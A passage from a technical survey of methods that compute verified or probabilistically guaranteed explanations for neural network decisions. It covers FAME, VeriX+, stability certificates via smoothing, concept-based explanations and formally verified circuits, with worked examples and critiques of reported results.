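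In 2023, Bassan and Katz reused results between calls and derived bounds on the size of the explanation. VeriX+, a 2024 successor to VeriX, uses binary search to make fewer calls. It tries to free a whole group of features in one call, and splits the group in half only if the call fails. According to Boumazouza and colleagues, this gives the same result as testing the features one at a time.

VeriX+ also tests the features in a different order, which can matter more than the number of calls. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) compared the two orders on a network with 20 hidden units trained on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. Explanations averaged 737 pixels with VeriX's order and 357 with VeriX+'s. They also report that earlier methods had proved explanations minimal only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU units.

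### Explaining a simplified network first

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the computation needed for each call by replacing the network with a smaller one. It merges neurons that behave similarly in the region under test and keeps track of the error this introduces. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's score. If the entire range for the original class is above the ranges for all other classes, the explanation is valid for the original network too.

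The paper illustrates this with a network that has three inputs and three hidden neurons. At the input (0,1,1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46. If features 2 and 3 are fixed and feature 1 can be anything from 0 to 1, the original network's scores lie between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. Merging all three hidden neurons into one widens these ranges to 12–28 and 31–59. The ranges still don't overlap, so the smaller network is enough to prove that {2,3} is sufficient.

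Fixing only feature 3 gives ranges of 4–28 and 17–59, which overlap and so don't settle whether {3} is sufficient. The algorithm then looks for a counterexample in the small network and runs it through the original one. If the original network's decision changes, the feature the algorithm tried to remove has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise, the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. With only two of the three neurons merged, the ranges are 8–22 and 37–55, which don't overlap, so {3} is sufficient.

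Without a time limit, this method returns the same explanation as the standard search, so its advantage is speed. The table compares the two on MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

| Dataset | Full search, standard | Full search, merged neurons | Time limit | Pixels at the limit, standard | Pixels at the limit, merged neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
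| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

Even the faster method needed almost three hours for an average traffic sign.

### Reusing work between calls

Verifiers for ReLU networks usually work by branch and bound. They first compute a rough bound on the output. If that bound is inconclusive, they pick a ReLU unit and treat its "on" and "off" states as separate cases, each of which allows a tighter bound. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units.

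Consecutive calls in a search for an explanation often differ by only one free feature, and De Palma and colleagues' program FaVeX uses this to save time. On a GTSRB network with 100 hidden units and *r* = 0.1, plain binary search took 477 seconds per image. Starting each call from the previous call's list of cases reduced this to 275 seconds. Starting each search for a counterexample from the input that came closest to being one in the previous call, and changing only the newly freed feature, reduced it further to 55 seconds. Finally, FaVeX stops testing groups after the first feature that fails on its own, which reduced the time to 30 seconds because large groups rarely succeed after that point.

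Many verifier calls time out on larger networks. When a call times out, the usual search keeps the feature being tested in the explanation, which is safe but leaves open whether the feature is necessary. De Palma and colleagues ran this search on a network with about 230,000 ReLU units, with a limit of 60 seconds per call. It took four hours per MNIST image and found no counterexamples, and its explanations contained 452 pixels on average.

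They therefore propose "verifier-optimal" explanations, which sort the features into three groups. A feature is invariant if the verifier proves it can be free, counterfactual if the verifier finds a counterexample, and unknown if the verifier times out. The explanation consists of the counterfactual and unknown features, but unlike in the usual search, the unknown features can vary in all later calls, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The table gives averages for MNIST.

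| ReLU units | Type of explanation | Radius | Images | Pixels listed | With a counterexample | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Usual | 0.1 | 100 | 71 | – | 21 s |
| 100 | Usual | 0.2 | 100 | 83 | – | 48 s |
| About 25,000 | Verifier-optimal | 0.25 | 10 | 255 | 160 | 10 min |
| About 230,000 | Verifier-optimal | 0.25 | 3 | 457 | 207 | 74 min |

These runs used one Nvidia RTX 6000 or 8000 graphics card. The two large networks were trained to resist adversarial examples up to a radius of 0.2, and this training also makes them easier to verify. The explanations use a slightly larger radius, presumably because many would be empty at 0.2.

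The new counterexamples are weaker evidence than those of VeriX. They can change unknown pixels, which the explanation holds fixed, so they do not prove that a listed pixel is necessary. De Palma and colleagues give an example with a nine-feature network trained on breast cancer data. The usual search returns {6,7,9}, while the new one returns {6,7,8,9}, because the counterexample for feature 8 also relies on changing the unknown feature 7. The verifier had already proved that feature 8 can be free when feature 7 is fixed.

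The larger set also conflicts with their definition, which requires that the verifier cannot prove that any further feature is free. So the proof that the algorithm always meets the definition has a gap. A second pass that keeps the unknown features fixed would catch such cases.

### Freeing many features with one certificate

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, frees many features at once without testing them in any particular order. It uses linear bounds, which enclose the network's output between weighted sums of the inputs. For each rival class *i*, such a bound limits how far its score can exceed the score of the original class. For a set *A* of features to free, the certificate is

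Φ(*A*) = the largest value, over all rival classes *i*, of *b*ᵢ + Σ *c*ᵢⱼ, summed over the features *j* in *A*.

Here *b*ᵢ is the value of the bound at the original input, and *c*ᵢⱼ is the most that feature *j* can add to it by changing by at most *r*. If Φ(*A*) is at most 0, no other class can score higher than the original one, so all the features in *A* can be free at the same time. The sum covers their joint effect, which testing each feature separately misses.

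Finding the largest such set is a knapsack problem. Each rival class has a budget of −*b*ᵢ, and each feature costs *c*ᵢⱼ of it. With two classes, the best solution is to free the cheapest features first. With more, the problem is NP-hard, so FAME uses a greedy rule that picks the feature whose largest share of any budget is smallest. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with budgets of 10 and 20 for two rival classes:

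| Feature | Cost for class 1 | Cost for class 2 | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

The rule frees feature 3 and then feature 1, for total costs of 5 and 11. Also freeing feature 2 would raise the cost for class 1 to 12, which is over budget, so feature 2 stays fixed.

Linear bounds become loose when many features can move. FAME therefore starts with bounds that are valid only when at most *m* features move at once, and uses them to free up to *m* features. It then computes new bounds for the region where the freed features and at most *m* others can move, and repeats.

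The three-variable network shows why this helps. For inputs within *r* = 0.4 of (1,1,1), its output is 1 − ReLU(*z*), where *z* = 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₃, and the decision changes when *z* exceeds 1/2. At the original input, *z* is 0.

If all three features can move, *z* ranges from −0.4 to 0.8. The tightest straight line above ReLU(*z*) on this range is (2/3)(*z* + 0.4). At *z* = 0 its value is 0.267, which leaves a budget of 0.233. Freeing *x*₁ can raise *z* by 0.4 and therefore the line's value by 0.267. This exceeds the budget, so the certificate fails even though freeing *x*₁ is safe.

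If only *x*₃ and one other feature can change, *z* stays between −0.4 and 0.4, and the line becomes (*z* + 0.4)/2. The budget is now 0.3 and freeing *x*₁ uses 0.2 of it, so the certificate succeeds. Freeing *x*₃ uses none of it, because lowering *x*₃ only lowers *z*. FAME can therefore free *x*₁ and *x*₃ and return {2}, a smallest explanation at this radius.

When no further group qualifies, FAME tests the remaining features one by one with linear bounds. Boumazouza and colleagues warn that two features might pass together even if neither passes alone. This cannot happen with a single set of bounds, because the values *c*ᵢⱼ are never negative.

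The explanation at this stage is guaranteed to be sufficient, but it may include unnecessary features because the bounds were too loose to free them. To prove minimality, FAME first uses adversarial attacks to find counterexamples for as many features as possible, then runs VeriX+ with an exact verifier on the rest.

The table gives average explanation sizes and times on a laptop-class Apple M2 Pro processor with 16 GB of memory. The radius was 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB.

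| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, minimality not proved | FAME followed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

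When both methods prove that their sets are minimal, FAME is 1.3 times as fast as VeriX+ on the convolutional GTSRB network, about six times as fast on the fully connected GTSRB network, and no faster on the fully connected MNIST network. Boumazouza and colleagues highlight a 25-fold speed-up on the convolutional GTSRB network, but the 185 seconds for VeriX+ include the search for a minimal set and the 7.4 seconds for FAME do not.

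In practice, the exact verifier removed few additional features. For the convolutional GTSRB network, the attacks left an average of 220 of the 322 features undecided, and the verifier removed none of them. The largest reduction was about nine features, on the convolutional MNIST network. FAME's explanations can be smaller than the minimal ones from VeriX+ because a network has many subset-minimal explanations of different sizes, and the two methods find different ones.

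On the fully connected GTSRB network, FAME's explanations were 6% larger than those of VeriX+. That comparison may be unreliable, because FAME's average explanation size rose from 243 features after the first round to 333 at the end, even though further rounds can only remove features from an explanation. The two averages may cover different images.

All four networks are very small. The fully connected ones have only 20 hidden units, and the GTSRB networks distinguish ten types of sign. To test FAME on a deeper network, Boumazouza and colleagues used a residual network for CIFAR-10 with five convolutional layers, taken from a verification competition. They set the radius to 2/255, or two brightness levels out of 255. VeriX+ consistently ran out of time or memory, even on an Nvidia A100 graphics card with 80 GB of memory.

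FAME's first round freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average, while repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. That leaves an explanation of 548 pixels, more than half the image. The complete procedure, which adds the one-by-one tests, should free at least as many pixels as the repeated rounds, but it freed only 241 on average. Boumazouza and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### Conditions on neurons and on single classes

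In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) compute explanations that are logical formulas over the inputs. Every input that satisfies the formula gets the original decision. The formula can express a relation such as "*x*₁ + *x*₂ is large enough compared with *x*₃", which a list of fixed features cannot. It need not describe a box around the input, and there is no radius.

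The solver used by Kolárik and colleagues first proves that the network cannot assign the original input to any other class. From this proof it extracts an interpolant, a more general condition on the inputs that still rules out every other class. This takes one query instead of one per feature, but the query is hard because the solver may have to consider both states of every ReLU unit. Kolárik and colleagues therefore fix some or all of the units in the state they have at the original input, and add to the explanation the conditions that keep them in that state.

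Suppose the three-variable network receives (0.9, 0.8, 0.9). All three of its units are on, and while they stay on, the output is simply *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃. The explanation then consists of the conditions that keep the units on, together with

*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃ ≥ 1/2.

The explanation covers (0.6, 0.9, 0.9), for example, where two features have changed at once. When every unit is fixed, as here, one can write down the most general explanation for their pattern without a solver. A solver is needed when some units are left free. One setting leaves free only the units that switch between the original input and a nearby adversarial example.

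Kolárik and colleagues tested image networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 units each and set time limits of 10 to 15 minutes. The earlier version of the method, which fixes nothing, always timed out by the fourth layer. Fixing every unit worked best on GTSRB and two medical datasets but timed out on some deeper networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. VeriX was much slower on images and slightly faster on one of the medical datasets.

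Surprisingly, fixing units did not make the explanations less general. On small heart-attack networks, explanations with every unit fixed covered all the inputs covered by those with no units fixed. This is probably because the solver generalises better from simpler constraints. But the formulas can be megabytes long, so readers need other software to interpret them. The networks are also deep but not large, with at most 700 hidden units in the main image tests.

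*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) introduces ViTaX, a method that focuses on one chosen wrong class. For a self-driving car, for example, mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is more dangerous than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between the original class and the dangerous one. It then uses binary search to find how many pixels, counting from the top of the ranking, can change by up to *r* before the verifier can no longer rule out the dangerous class.

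The listed pixels are therefore the ones that can change while all others stay fixed, the reverse of a sufficient reason. The guarantee also covers only the chosen class, so the same changes might still cause the network to classify the stop sign as a "no passing" sign.

### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to verify because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input. A verifier that uses linear bounds must enclose each product between an upper and a lower plane. For example, if two numbers *q* and *k* lie between 0 and 1, *q* and *k* are both upper bounds on their product. An earlier verifier always used the same one of these bounds. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) instead search for the best weighted average of the two for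 each product.

The tests covered sentiment classifiers with one to six layers, and TinyBERT, a compact language model with four. On the six-layer networks, the largest radius that could be verified was up to 3.6 times that of the earlier method. These tests changed only one word at a time. To explain a 20-word review by five of its words, a verifier would have to let the other 15 change together. The radius also applies to the numerical vectors that represent words, so the region within it may not contain any other actual word.

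### Certainty nearby or high probability further away

The region within a given radius contains only a tiny fraction of all completions. FAME's average explanation for the convolutional MNIST network leaves 662 pixels free. At *r* = 0.05, each can move through at most a tenth of its full range, so the guarantee covers at most one part in 10⁶⁶² of the completions. Even at *r* = 0.25, with 457 pixels fixed, it covers only about one part in 10⁹⁸.

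Conversely, a probabilistic guarantee under uniform completions does not ensure that the decision holds near the original. The precision can be 0.99 even if every completion near the original gets a different decision, because these completions make up far less than 1% of the total. Sampling only within the radius would measure how the network handles small random noise, but would probably miss the rare inputs that an attacker looks for.

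The verifier's proof is valuable to someone worried about small malicious changes, because it shows that no attack within *r* can succeed without changing a listed pixel. But it covers only images that look almost the same as the original, so someone who wants to know why the network classifies the image as a 7 would learn more from high precision on varied, realistic completions.

One set of features can also have both guarantees. If 299 random completions of an explanation from FAME all keep the decision, we can be 95% confident that the explanation's precision is at least 0.99. If some completions change the decision, the explanation may be reliable only near the original input.

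*Explaining, Fast and Slow* compared Anchors, a probabilistic method, with verifier-based methods on the same networks. Anchors took about half a second per MNIST image, while the search with merged neurons took 122 seconds. But only 25% of the Anchors explanations for MNIST were sufficient within the radius, and the share fell to 17% on GTSRB and 3% on CIFAR-10. Anchors does not aim for strict sufficiency, so these figures mainly confirm that high estimated precision does not prove sufficiency.

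Most of the difference in length between verifier-based and probabilistic explanations on MNIST probably comes from the networks and tasks. The verifier-based explanations above have between 71 and 457 pixels, while the probabilistic ones that Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva computed at τ = 0.99 have about 9 to 13. But their binarized networks only had to tell two digits apart, and even the strict explanations for those networks had just 19 to 30 pixels. Allowing exceptions shortened these by a factor of three at most.

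## Guarantees for large vision and language models

The verifier-based explanations above cover networks for small images, such as handwritten digits and traffic signs. For larger models, researchers choose a question they can answer by running the network a few hundred times, or build explanations from a few dozen large features instead of thousands of pixels.

### Revealing more of the input

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) shows a photograph that a vision transformer classifies as a goldfish. The classification stays the same when everything outside a chosen quarter of the image is blank, but changes to "axolotl" when one more patch is revealed.

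An explanation is **stable** if this cannot happen. Let *x*_T be the input with every feature outside the set *T* replaced by zero. A set *S* is stable if

*f*(*x*_T) = *f*(*x*_S) for every *T* that contains *S*.

Here, a hidden feature either keeps its original value or is set to zero. *T* can also be the whole input, so a stable set on its own always produces the original decision.

Checking the definition of stability directly is infeasible for most images. If an explanation shows 16 of 64 patches, there are 2⁴⁸ subsets of the remaining patches to check. Xue and colleagues therefore relax the definition in two ways. Incremental stability covers sets that add at most *k* features to the explanation, and decremental stability covers sets that remove at most *k* features from the full input.

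### Certifying stability by smoothing

The certificate applies to a smoothed version of the classifier, which runs the original network on many masked copies of the input and averages the class probabilities. Each copy keeps each visible feature with probability λ.

Revealing one more feature affects only the copies that keep it, which are a share λ of the total. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so no average can move by more than λ. The lead of the top class over the second therefore shrinks by at most 2λ per added feature, and the decision is safe for up to

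*k* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / (2λ)

additions, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two highest averages. With λ = 1/8 and averages of 0.80 and 0.05, *k* is 3. The same formula, applied to the full image, gives the number of features that can safely be removed.

The argument depends only on the probability of keeping each feature, so the choices for different features can be strongly correlated. Independent choices would require 2⁶⁴ runs, one per mask, for an exact average. Xue and colleagues instead place the features at random positions on a circle with 64 steps, rotate the circle one step at a time, and keep whichever features fall in a fixed arc. This produces 64 masks, and with λ = 1/8 each feature appears in exactly eight of them. The average is exact after 64 runs, so the certificate has no failure probability.

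However, it holds only for small *k*. The lead cannot exceed 1, so *k* is at most 1/(2λ), or four patches at λ = 1/8. The two relaxed versions together imply full stability only if *k* is at least half the number of hidden patches. For 48 hidden patches, λ must be at most 1/48, and the network would then receive at most about 1.3 patches of the full image on average.

Four patches are also few enough to test by brute force. At 1,000 images per second, a program can try all 213,053 ways to reveal at most four of 48 patches in under four minutes. This gives an equally certain result for the original network, whereas smoothing certifies a different classifier, though it needs only 64 runs.

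That classifier is usually less accurate. Xue and colleagues tested a vision transformer and ResNet50, a convolutional network with about 25 million weights, on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet. They also tested RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on classifying the sentiment of tweets. Even after they fine-tuned each network on masked inputs, accuracy fell as λ decreased, most sharply for ResNet50. The transformers were less affected by missing features.

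Certified radii were larger for removing features from the full image than for adding them to the explanation, because the network's confidence is higher when more of the image is visible. When an attack program searched for additions that changed the decision, it often found none until the additions covered up to half the image. The certificates are therefore probably very conservative, although an attack can miss additions that would change the decision.

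### Soft stability

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, drop the requirement that every addition keep the decision. Their **stability rate** is the share of sets with at most *k* added features for which it stays the same. They call this relaxed form of stability soft stability, and a rate of 1 is the same as incremental stability. The algorithm estimates the rate for any classifier, without smoothing:

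1. Choose how many features to add, from 0 to *k*, with probability proportional to the number of such sets.
2. Choose that many hidden features at random and reveal them.
3. Run the network and note whether the decision is the same as for the explanation alone.
4. Repeat *N* times and report the share of agreements.

This is the earlier sampling procedure with masked inputs instead of random completions, so Hoeffding's inequality gives the same sample sizes. Jin and colleagues use ε = δ = 0.1, which requires 150 runs regardless of the network's size.

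They divide each photograph into 196 patches and use the 49 with the highest importance scores as the explanation. At *k* = 3, there are 529,544 possible sets of added patches, and 97.9% of them contain exactly three. The rate therefore barely reflects the effect of smaller additions. If adding any one patch changed the decision but adding any two or three did not, the rate would still be 99.97%. Jin and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, which estimates a separate rate for each number of added patches and reports the lowest.

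They also describe a sample in which the decision never changes as a certificate of "hard" stability, meaning that no addition can change it. But 150 agreements give only 90% confidence that at most 1.5% of the additions change the decision. If exactly one of the 529,544 sets changed the decision, 150 draws would have a 0.03% chance of including that set.

In the tests, the sampled guarantees remained informative for much larger additions than the smoothed ones. But Jin and colleagues measure the two differently. For smoothing, they count the images on which *no* addition of a given size can change the decision, while for sampling they average the share of additions that leave it unchanged. They acknowledge that a statistical certificate may not be enough when an adversary chooses the additions.

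The stability rate is more useful for comparing explanation methods. On ImageNet, the patches chosen by LIME and by SHAP, which scores features by their average contribution across many combinations, were more stable than those chosen by gradient-based methods. All the methods chose patches that were more stable than random ones. On 10,653 tweets classified by RoBERTa, the methods were harder to tell apart by stability.

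### Mild smoothing

Jin and colleagues also found that a little smoothing makes explanations more stable. With λ of at least 0.5, the network receives at least half the visible features. That is too many for the earlier formula to give a useful certificate, but it preserves much more accuracy than a smaller λ does. Stability improved most for ResNet50 and the smaller ResNet18, less for the transformer RoBERTa, and least for the vision transformer. Smoothing over 32 random masks, as in this experiment, raises the 150 runs to 4,800.

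Their explanation is that smoothing weakens combinations of features. If an effect requires two particular patches, both remain after masking with probability λ², so the effect shrinks to λ² of its original size. An effect that requires ten patches shrinks to λ¹⁰. They derive from this that smoothing multiplies the gap between 1 and a lower bound on the stability rate by λ, so a bound of 0.8 would become 0.9 at λ = 0.5.

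This theorem assumes that the distance to the decision boundary stays the same, but smoothing can shrink that distance too. Suppose the original class's lead over its rival is a plain weighted sum of the visible features. Smoothing then multiplies every lead by λ and changes no decisions, so the stability rate cannot improve. The case for mild smoothing therefore rests more on the experiments than on the theorem.

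### Stable explanations that are not sufficient

A stable explanation need not be a probabilistic sufficient reason, because stability is tested by masking the hidden features rather than giving them random values. For example, the function (*x*₁ AND *x*₂) OR NOT *x*₃ has the value 1 at the input (1,0,0). Masking replaces hidden features with 0, and *x*₂ and *x*₃ are already 0, so the network receives either (0,0,0) or (1,0,0) whichever features are revealed. The function has the value 1 at both.

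The empty set is therefore always stable, but its precision under uniform completions is 5/8, below a threshold of τ = 0.7. The strict sufficient reason is {3}, since *x*₃ = 0 guarantees the value 1, but no test based on masking can detect this. The same problem occurs in an image when a patch already has the colour of the mask.

A set can also be precise enough to qualify without being stable. At the input (1,1,1), the set {1} has a precision of 3/4, so it qualifies at τ = 0.7. Revealing only feature 1 gives the value 1, but revealing feature 3 as well gives (1,0,1), whose value is 0, so {1} is not stable.

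The two ideas coincide when every feature has two values and the mask always replaces a hidden feature's value with the other one, as it does at (1,1,1). Revealing every possible set of the remaining features then produces every completion exactly once. So if the explanation alone produces the original decision, its stability rate with no limit on added features equals its precision.

That last condition needs a separate check, because the stability rate compares each result with the decision on the *masked* input. If a network classifies a photograph as a turtle but the explanation alone as a coral reef, and every small addition to the explanation leaves the label "coral reef" unchanged, the explanation has a perfect stability rate for the wrong answer. One extra run of the network is enough to detect this.

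### Patches and words as features

Both stability methods treat a patch or a word fragment as one feature, and this alone makes many computations practical. At ε = 0.05 and a total δ of 0.05, one pass of the deletion search with random completions takes about 146 million network runs for the 50,176 pixels of a standard ImageNet picture, or 40 hours at 1,000 runs per second. With 64 patches, it takes about 100,000 runs, or less than two minutes. The search also has to fill the free patches, and a realistic generative model could easily take longer to run than the classifier.

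The guarantee then holds only for whole patches, so an explanation cannot separate a fish from the water in the same square, and a different grid can give a different explanation. Jin and colleagues note that their results depend on how they mask features and on keeping the top 25%, and that they tried only square patches.

### Human-readable concepts

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* explains image classifications using concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". It splits a classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a head, which turns the embedding into a class. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the decision even if any combination of the other concepts is erased from the embedding. For one group of ship photographs, "harbour" is enough. A contrastive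 explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the decision.

The concepts come from CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. The method averages CLIP's embeddings of several captions that mention a harbour and treats the average as the direction for "harbour". For other classifiers, it first learns a linear map from their embeddings to CLIP's and another back.

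This definition is the same as stability, but with concepts instead of patches. Checking it directly is impossible with a vocabulary of 300 concepts, so the method assumes that the head is monotone: if a partly erased embedding gets the original decision, restoring another concept never changes that decision. Under this assumption, one run with every concept outside the explanation erased is enough to check the definition. The paper reports empirical support for the assumption but doesn't prove it for any network. Where the assumption fails, the run shows only that one altered embedding keeps the decision. Jin and colleagues' algorithm could measure how often the assumption fails for a given explanation by restoring random concepts.

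The tests used CLIP, ResNet18 and the older convolutional network VGG19 on photographs of animals and vehicles and on satellite images. A single image can have hundreds of explanations, so the method looks for ones that recur across images with the same outcome, such as trucks that the network misclassifies. In most of these groups, ten or fewer explanations covered every image, and explanations with one or two concepts tended to cover more images than longer ones.

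The results depend heavily on how the program erases a concept. For cars that ResNet18 classified correctly, one search algorithm found an average of 548 sufficient sets per image when it erased concepts by making the embedding perpendicular to them. With a second method, which rebuilds the embedding from a few concepts, it found 92. With a third, which removes whatever a linear classifier could use to detect the concept, it found none within the ten-hour limit. The second method often changed VGG19's decision even when it erased nothing, so the experiments on that network did not include it.

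Such an explanation establishes only that the head outputs this class when given this altered embedding. Whether the direction labelled "harbour" represents harbours depends on CLIP and the linear map, and the altered embedding may not correspond to any possible image. The most widely shared explanations for satellite images of annual crops included "fairy" and "coal". This may be because the classifier relies on irrelevant features or because the concept directions are inaccurate. The paper suggests that poor linear maps could account for VGG19's many implausible explanations.

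### Circuits with provable guarantees

An explanation can also consist of parts of the network. A circuit is a set of internal components, such as neurons, that reproduces the network's behaviour when the other components no longer respond to the input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to prove two properties of circuits:

- **Input robustness:** for every input within a radius *r* of some given examples, the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's. The other components have fixed values, usually zero.
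- **Patching robustness:** for the given examples, the outputs stay equally close when the other components take any values that the network itself would produce for some input in the region.

To prove input robustness, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one network with a shared input, then use the verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. For patching robustness, the joined network has two inputs, one for the circuit and one that determines the values of everything outside the circuit.

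The search drops components one at a time, as in the deletion algorithm for features. Hadad and colleagues compared it with a version that checks the tolerance only on the three examples used for each circuit. The table gives average results for input robustness. The TaxiNet network estimates an aircraft's position from runway images.

| Dataset | Components in the network | Radius | Size, checked on examples only | Share of these that are robust | Size, verified | Time to verify |
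|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

(Hadad and colleagues give the MNIST network 31 neurons, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

Verified circuits were only slightly larger, while most of the others failed somewhere in the region. The baseline is weak, though, because it tests only the three examples. Testing a few hundred random inputs near each example would have taken seconds and might have caught many of the failures.

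The circuits also grow quickly with the radius. On MNIST, increasing the radius from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the average size from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. For patching robustness on CIFAR-10, the verified circuits took an hour and a half to find and contained 65.6 of the 72 filters (91%), too many to explain much about how the network works.

For the three image classifiers, the tolerance applies only to the score of the correct class, so a verified circuit may still predict a different class. In a separate MNIST test, Hadad and colleagues required the circuit to preserve half of the correct class's lead over the runner-up, and these circuits averaged 12.0 neurons.

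They also distinguish four kinds of minimality, including a very weak one, **quasi-minimal**, which requires only that at least one component be necessary. A toy network from the paper illustrates the differences. Its six components compute *x*₂, *x*₁, *x*₁, *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ and 0, where XOR is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. The output is the XOR of all six, which equals *x*₂.

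| Kind of minimality | Example | Why it is not minimal in a stronger sense |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | all six | the sixth component is always 0 |
| Locally minimal | {1,2,3} | dropping 2 and 3 together leaves {1} |
| Subset-minimal | {2,4} | {1} is smaller |
| Smallest | {1} | – |

The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit is the first five components, but removing any one of them changes the output, so the circuit is locally minimal.

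One pass of the search gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a valid circuit always leaves it valid. Hadad and colleagues prove this for circuits with both kinds of robustness, provided that any mixture of component values from different inputs could also arise from a single input. Ordinary networks with several layers do not meet this condition, because the first layer's values determine the second's, and second-layer values taken from another input will generally not match. The theorem therefore does not establish whether the circuits in the experiments are subset-minimal. The same problem affects a method for computing a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, because its proof also assumes that adding components keeps a circuit valid. The robustness proofs require neither this assumption nor the condition on mixed values.

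All four networks are tiny by current standards. The MNIST network, for example, has 10,479 weights. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger models as verifiers improve, but acknowledge that it cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

### Large language models

RoBERTa is the only language model in these experiments, and it sorted short tweets into a few categories. The work on concepts leaves large language models for future research, and the circuits come from image networks. The *MAnchors* experiments on Llama 3 8B, described earlier, come closer to a guarantee for a large language model, but their stated confidence was only 40%.

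A model's size alone does not prevent a better guarantee. Suppose a large language model reads a customer's complaint and answers "refund" or "no refund". Estimating the stability rate of a chosen set of words takes 150 queries at ε = δ = 0.1, the same as for RoBERTa, and needs no access to the weights. If the model picks its answers partly at random, the estimate still works, but it includes disagreement caused by that randomness as well as by the added words. Running the unchanged complaint several times would show how much disagreement comes from randomness alone.

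Free-form answers are harder because two replies can express the same decision in different words. Someone has to define when answers match, and if another model does the matching, the guarantee also covers that model's judgement. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* notes that a language model writes its answer one piece at a time, each depending on the ones before. The paper therefore suggests that explanations would have to specify when each concept matters as well as which ones do.

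## Models and explanation forms that make guarantees cheaper

The hardness theorems concern the task of explaining one given decision of an arbitrary network with a small feature set. Researchers have found faster methods by changing this task, though each change has a drawback. Some methods explain the whole model or only typical inputs, others replace the feature set with a weighted rule, and others restrict the model.

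### One explanation for the whole model

A global explanation is a single feature set *S* for all inputs. Bassan and colleagues judge it by *v*(*S*), the precision of *S* for the decision on *x*, averaged over random inputs *x*. The set qualifies if *v*(*S*) is at least τ. Koriche and Bounia's algorithm, described earlier, uses the same average but fixes the number of features instead of the threshold τ.

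Bassan and colleagues prove that *v* is **monotone** under any distribution, meaning that adding a feature never lowers it. If the features are independent, *v* is also **supermodular**, meaning that a feature adds at least as much to a large set as to a smaller set inside it. For *S* contained in *S′* and a feature *t* outside both,

*v*(*S* ∪ {*t*}) − *v*(*S*) ≤ *v*(*S′* ∪ {*t*}) − *v*(*S′*).

The function (*x*₁ AND *x*₂) OR NOT *x*₃ illustrates both properties under uniform inputs.

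| Features fixed | Average precision over all inputs | Precision at (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.531 | 0.625 |
| {1} or {2} | 0.563 | 0.75 |
| {3} | 0.813 | 0.25 |
| {1,2} | 0.625 | 1 |
| {1,3} or {2,3} | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | 1 |

Adding a feature never lowers the value in the middle column, but it can lower the value in the right one. Feature 1 adds 0.031 to the empty set, 0.063 to {2} or {3}, and 0.125 to {2,3}.

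To see why averaging restores monotonicity, group the inputs by their values on *S*. If a share *p* of a group gets the answer yes, each of these inputs has precision *p* and each of the others has precision 1 − *p*, so the group's average is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Now fix another yes/no feature. This splits the group into two parts that make up shares *P* and 1 − *P* of it, with yes-rates *a* and *b*. The average rises by

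2*P*(1 − *P*)(*a* − *b*)²,

which is never negative. For example, four inputs have *x*₁ = 1. Fixing *x*₃ as well lowers the precision at (1,1,1) from 3/4 to 1/2. But it raises the precision at (1,0,1) from 1/4 to 1/2, and at the two inputs with *x*₃ = 0 from 3/4 to 1.

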